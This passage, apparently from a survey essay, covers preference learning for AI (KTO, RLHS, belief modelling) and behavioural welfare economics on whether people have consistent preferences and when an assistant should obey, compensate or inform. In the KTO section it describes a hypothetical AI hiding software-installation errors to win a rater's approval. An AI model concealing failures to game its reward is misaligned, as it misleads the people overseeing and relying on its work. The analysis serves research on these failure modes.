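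*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with a related source of error. It calculates beliefs from the AI's learned model of the dynamics, and traces how mistakes in that model lead to wrong beliefs and then to a wrong reward function. Its bound on the final error is also a theorem. The paper says that the benefit of using beliefs depends on how accurate they are and on what comparisons are available.

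Changing what the rater knows may be easier than modelling it. Lang and colleagues suggest giving raters a full view of some of the AI's work, though this takes more resources, or letting them question the AI about what it did. *RLHS* (2025) starts from the idea that people are harder to influence about outcomes they have already experienced, because they are less uncertain about them than about future ones. A rater who had used the installed software for a week would know whether it worked, and her average mark would be 0.5 whether or not the AI had hidden its errors. This seems better than estimating beliefs when results become clear quickly, but it helps less with problems such as a security flaw that nobody exploits for years.

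### Training on a model of bias

Prospect theory has also reached training on ratings, and researchers have tested this use of it on real language models. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train a model on outputs that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, one at a time, so nobody has to compare pairs. The score of an output is

r = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

which measures how much more likely the model has become to answer prompt x with output y than it was before this training. The objective, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), then assigns the output a human value:

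v = λ_D · σ( β · (r − z) ) if it is desirable, and v = λ_U · σ( β · (z − r) ) if it is undesirable

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as before, and z is a reference point based on the average score of the model's own outputs. β sets how quickly v levels off on either side of z. Training raises the average of v.

KTO keeps little of the original theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced Tversky and Kahneman's power function because it made the calculations unstable, and left out probability weighting because people don't see the probabilities of a language model's possible outputs. They also replaced the measured loss-aversion parameter with two settings, λ_D and λ_U, that an engineer can choose. They kept the idea that people judge gains and losses from a reference point and become less sensitive further away from it. With β and both λs at 1, the curve's slope is 0.25 at the reference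 point but only 0.045 three units away on either side, so training concentrates on outputs near the reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies KTO to image generators, reports that it copes well with noisy feedback. The curve's shape could explain this, because an output with the wrong label will often be far from the reference point on the wrong side, where it has little effect.

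Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, on tests that included mathematical problems and judgements by people and by GPT-4. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. *MR-Align* (2025) has since used the same objective to train models to be more accurate about facts. These practical advantages concern the quality of the outputs, which can improve without a more accurate account of the people who rated them.

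The evidence that the resemblance to human psychology matters is weaker. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO and the algorithm usually used for RLHF also imply value functions of this general kind. They compared DPO and a simplified version of that algorithm with two methods that don't imply such functions, on seven language models. The first two did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. The four methods also differ in many other ways. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that the question is hard to settle, and conclude that no method with this kind of value function is best for every purpose.

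KTO also uses prospect theory for a different purpose from the bias models discussed so far. Evans and colleagues modelled Alice's temptation to stop at the doughnut shop so that an AI could infer what she wanted despite it. KTO is designed to maximise the value of an output as people perceive it. If the rater of the software installer marks a clean log as desirable nine times out of ten, the AI gets desirable marks for 90% of its attempts when it suppresses errors and 45% when it shows them. KTO would push it towards suppressing them, as standard RLHF does, because its formula has no term for what the rater didn't see.

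## Is there a consistent set of preferences beneath the mistakes?

In an experiment that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler reported in 1990, students valued a coffee mug. One group chose between the mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. The other group received the mug first and then said at which prices they would sell it. Their median was $7.12, although both groups could go home with either the mug or the money. An AI could attribute the gap to loss aversion and correct for it, but it would still have to decide which valuation to correct. The sellers may overvalue the mug because they dislike losing it, or the choosers may undervalue it because they haven't yet imagined owning it.

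Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use this case to question the assumption, usually built into both kinds of human model, that a person has consistent preferences which an AI would find if it removed her errors. With a bias model, the AI removes the bias formula, and with a belief-and-constraint model it replaces her mistaken beliefs and lifts the limits on her thinking.

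### The inner rational agent

Behavioural welfare economics tries to judge how well off people are when their choices are inconsistent. Many economists in this field treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes and work out what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. On Infante and colleagues' account, it rests on four premises:

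1. People's choices depend on things that give them no good reason to choose differently, such as which food is at the front of a cafeteria counter.
2. Their real preferences are the ones they would act on with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.
3. Those preferences don't depend on where the food is. If they did, they would be no better a guide than the original choices.
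4. Those preferences are people's own judgements, not an expert's measure of what is good for them.

Infante and colleagues accept that choices depend on irrelevant things. But they argue that if preferences are a person's own judgements, no outside fact guarantees that they are consistent, so some kind of reasoning in her mind has to make them so. Economists haven't described that reasoning. Instead, they assume what Infante and colleagues call the inner rational agent, a perfectly rational agent inside each person whose plans go wrong because of the faulty psychology around it.

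"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" uses a man called Joe to test whether people have consistent preferences beneath their mistakes. Joe takes cream cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly what each food would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it, but those facts don't determine how much health should count against enjoyment. If his reasoning leaves that open, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. We could insist that a rational person must rank the two foods, but then SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking that Joe never had.

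Some mistakes are easy to identify because the options, unlike cake and fruit, have an objective ranking. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, it is safe to assume that customers want the lower bill, so someone who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake. Oprea's participants who turned down a guaranteed $2 also made a mistake.

The argument shows only that removing people's errors doesn't guarantee consistent preferences; people may still have such preferences. Regular behaviour doesn't guarantee them either. Aronowitz describes a Galton box, in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell curve, although nothing in the box stores a bell curve. Similarly, a diner could favour one dish in a regular pattern without having a ranking stored in her mind. Aronowitz also points out that if we explain her reversals by her imprecise knowledge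 of her own tastes, we assume "a sort of built-in mini agent" inside her that is rational but lacks information. This is very close to the agent that Infante and colleagues doubt.

### Judging welfare by choices alone

Some defenders of purification think it doesn't need the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification requires only structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and not procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. This removes the implausible psychology, but Joe's attitudes would fit together equally well whether he ranked cake or fruit first. Hausman denies that sound reasoning must rank every pair of options, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

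Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give up the search for hidden preferences. They define what is better for a person by what she chooses:

x is better than y if she never chooses y when x is available

The rule covers every situation the economist counts as relevant and ignores features such as an item's position on the counter. Joe sometimes takes the cake and sometimes the fruit, so under this rule neither is better for him. If he never takes a stale sandwich when cake or fruit is available, the cake and the fruit are both better than the sandwich.

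This ranking never forms a circle, however erratic the person is. Suppose a ranked above b, b above c, and c above a. Offered all three, she couldn't choose b because a is available, c because b is, or a because c is. But she has to choose something (taking nothing counts as an option), so there can't be such a circle.

The rule doesn't settle which option a person prefers when her choices conflict. A hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the larger reward, then takes the smaller one on the day. Bernheim and Rangel observe that some people would trust the earlier choice, because she made it free of temptation. Others would trust the later one, because people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Which view is right can't be determined from her choices, so Bernheim and Rangel leave the two rewards unranked. An AI that treats her impatience as a bias assumes that the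 earlier choice is the one to trust.

But the rule can leave many options unranked. Someone may choose strawberry jam over any one other flavour, yet buy nothing when the shop has thirty flavours. We then can't use the rule to tell whether she is better off with the jam or with nothing. To reach firmer conclusions, an economist has to discard some choices. The driver who only wants to get home takes the closed motorway when she hasn't heard about the accident and the side road when she has. If both choices count, the rule ranks neither road above the other, but if the economist discards the choice she made in ignorance, the side road is better for her.

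Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, proposes a way to decide which choices to discard. In his example, Norma can have a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She prefers apples to pears, but picks the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. Her mistake is in her judgement about the boxes, which is indirect because she only wants the fruit inside, and not in her direct judgement about the fruit. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has found many faulty indirect judgements but has never shown a direct one to be wrong, and that an analyst who thinks Norma likes apples too much is merely disagreeing with her.

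Bernheim finds common definitions of a mistake circular. Economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and then infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. He avoids this by treating a choice as suspect when the person misunderstands what it leads to, which an economist can check without knowing her true preferences. He doubts that people have true preferences in the usual sense. He thinks they probably weigh up the many sides of an experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. If the price someone will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is put, he concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

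### Values without a common scale

Like earlier critics, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that noisy rationality leaves out systematic errors and that any list of biases is incomplete. They recommend resource rationality instead, because it suggests which errors to look for and gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. They also suggest it may help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating preferences from errors.

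Their other objections concern what people want. Handing someone $20 on Friday is worth more to you if you promised on Monday to do it. A reward function based only on the current state and action can't reflect this unless the designer includes the promise in the description of Friday's state.

A reward function also gives each option a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. She may find neither better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, an extra $100 in one country would make her choose it, and it probably wouldn't.

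The deepest objection is that preferences come from reasons and values, such as health, beauty or honesty, and a ranking leaves those out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options on each value separately, weighs the values against one another if she can, and then decides. Suppose Joe gives fruit 9 for health and 4 for enjoyment, and gives cake 2 for health and 8 for enjoyment. Fruit scores higher overall if health counts for more than 36% of the total. If Joe is sure that health should count for at least half, he prefers fruit. If he can say only that it should count for between 20% and 50%, he has no preference yet, and where the food is placed may determine which he picks. A model with these stages could also predict whether he will choose a dish he has never seen, which a ranking of cake and fruit can't.

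Resource rationality answers only the objection about errors. It starts from a utility function and explains why a person with limited time falls short of the best choice. SuperReasoner is Joe with the cost of thinking removed. If Joe has no ranking of cake and fruit, removing that cost won't give him one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point, noting that most work on resource rationality still represents preferences as a single number. They don't test their proposed three-stage model, which would be harder for an AI to fit than a reward function because it has more unknowns.

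### Correcting a belief and correcting a value

The possibility that people have no consistent preferences beneath their mistakes is a bigger problem for bias models than for models of mistaken beliefs. Infante and colleagues discuss a method by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. She fits prospect theory to those answers, removes loss aversion and probability weighting from the fitted model, and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility. An AI does the same thing if it uses prospect theory to infer a reward function and then acts on that function without the biases.

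Infante and colleagues ask what error the patient has made. If a survey tells her that a risk is 1%, she will say it is 1% when asked, even though she behaves as if she thought it was larger. Resetting her loss aversion relies on the judgement that losses shouldn't count for more than gains, and nothing in her answers shows that she shares that judgement.

A pilot's mistaken belief about how far a unit of thrust moves her craft is different, because anyone can measure the distance. Economists can check some beliefs in a similar way. Kőszegi and Rabin use people's bets on money to do this, then work out what those people would have chosen with correct beliefs.

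The advantage disappears if the AI merely relabels a bias as a belief. It could describe the patient as wrongly believing that the risk is 5%, which would make it look as if a measurement could correct her error. But she doesn't believe that, and would say so if asked. The approach also has more trouble with constraints than with beliefs. To remove a limit on thinking, the AI has to work out what the person would want after unlimited thought, and for Joe there may be no answer.

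Like the doctor, an AI sometimes has to act anyway. For such cases Infante and colleagues suggest what they call regularisation. An economist who maps unemployment has to give everyone one home address, including people who have two or none, and nobody thinks this uncovers their true address. A doctor could likewise set loss aversion to neutral because she needs a workable rule, without claiming to have found what the patient really wants.

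### Obeying, compensating or informing

Suppose the pilot commands four units of thrust. The AI believes each unit moves the craft two metres, but suspects she thinks each unit moves it only one. It can obey her, compensate by halving the command, or tell her what it thinks she has misunderstood.

| The real situation | Where she wants to go | If the AI obeys | If the AI halves her command |
|---|---|---|---|
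| A unit moves the craft 2 metres, but she thinks 1 | 4 metres | 8 metres | 4 metres |
| A unit moves it 2 metres, and she knows this | 8 metres | 8 metres | 4 metres |
| An engine has failed, so a unit moves it 1 metre, and only she knows | 4 metres | 4 metres | 2 metres |

Her command is the same in every row, so the AI can't use it to tell which row applies. If the AI tells her that each unit moves the craft two metres, she can change the command, confirm it, or reply that an engine has failed. Telling her therefore also protects against the AI's own mistakes, which silent compensation would hide.

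Let p be the probability that she is mistaken. The expected harm from obeying her is p times the harm her error would do, and the expected harm from compensating is 1 − p times the harm of overriding her when she is right. Suppose both harms are 10, and the time and attention a message takes count as a harm of 1. Telling her is then best whenever p is between 10% and 90%, provided that she understands the message. If the craft will hit the dock in two seconds and the message takes three, she can't use it, so the AI should compensate if p is above 50%. If wrongly overriding her would do four times as much harm as obeying her error, the AI should compensate only if p is above 80%.

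Silently compensating for people's mistakes helped the Lunar Lander players in Reddy and colleagues' study, and teaching helped the people who steered the robot arm in Tian and colleagues' study. Neither study compared silent compensation with an explanation in words. A fair comparison would have to keep testing people after the assistant was switched off.

A saver who is afraid of investing in shares is a harder case. Suppose she refuses a fund that has an even chance of gaining her $3,000 or losing her $1,500, which is an average gain of $750. She may think the chance of a loss is 70%, in which case she would expect to lose $150 on average. Or she may know the odds but weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, as the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study did, so that the fund is worth about −$190 to her. Or she may need the money for next year's rent, which the AI has no information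 about.

An AI that compensated for her caution would buy the fund in all three cases. If it instead tells her the odds, she will buy the fund only if her belief about them was her reason for refusing. The decision isn't urgent, so the AI can wait for her answer. If she still refuses because she hates losses, no measurement can show that she is wrong. The AI can tell her what her caution costs on average and leave the decision to her.

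She may change her mind when she sees that. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his own answers to two questions about gambles broke the rules of rational choice he had proposed. He restated the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, decided that one answer was an error and reversed it. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they see no reason to rule out that thinking about the gambles in another way would have led him to reverse the other answer.

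### Who should decide?

The best-known argument for steering people's choices is Sunstein and Thaler's, which Infante and colleagues discuss at length. A cafeteria manager has to put something at the front of the counter, and whatever she puts there will sell better. Sunstein and Thaler argue that since she can't avoid influencing her customers, she should influence them in a way that makes them better off "as judged by themselves". An AI assistant is in the same position when it decides which fund to list first or whether to describe a risk as a chance of loss or of gain.

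Hausman and Welch agree that people often choose badly, but object to exploiting their psychological weaknesses, even for their own good, because this reduces people's control over their own judgements, whereas giving them reasons does not. Sugden goes further, arguing that people who know their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices. He maintains in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that people's opportunities to choose come before their welfare. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that Sugden's alternative has its own limitations.

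Sunstein and Thaler's argument gives a reason to think carefully about how an AI assistant presents options, but not to override a choice once the person has made it. A customer who wants cake can still take it from the back of the counter, whereas a pilot whose assistant silently halves her commands can't get the thrust she asked for, and may not know why.

An assistant can respect a person's choices and still question them. If someone asks it to sign her up for the more expensive of two otherwise identical electricity tariffs, silently obeying will cost her money every month, which the assistant could prevent by mentioning the price difference. If she has a reason for her choice, she can say so and still get the tariff she asked for.

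Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should aim to be a good assistant instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. A good assistant is unsure what a person wants, and it helps her choose well between options that are hard to compare without claiming to know which is best. It puts her values before her immediate requests, so if she wants to hurt someone in anger, it may try to dissuade her and may refuse to help. They see Reddy and colleagues' approach as an attempt to satisfy the preferences people would have if better informed, and consider this only a partial solution. It works for the pilot, whose aim stays the same when she learns about the thrust. It gives no guidance about someone who takes up painting to come to love art, because what she wants will change even though she wasn't wrong about anything.
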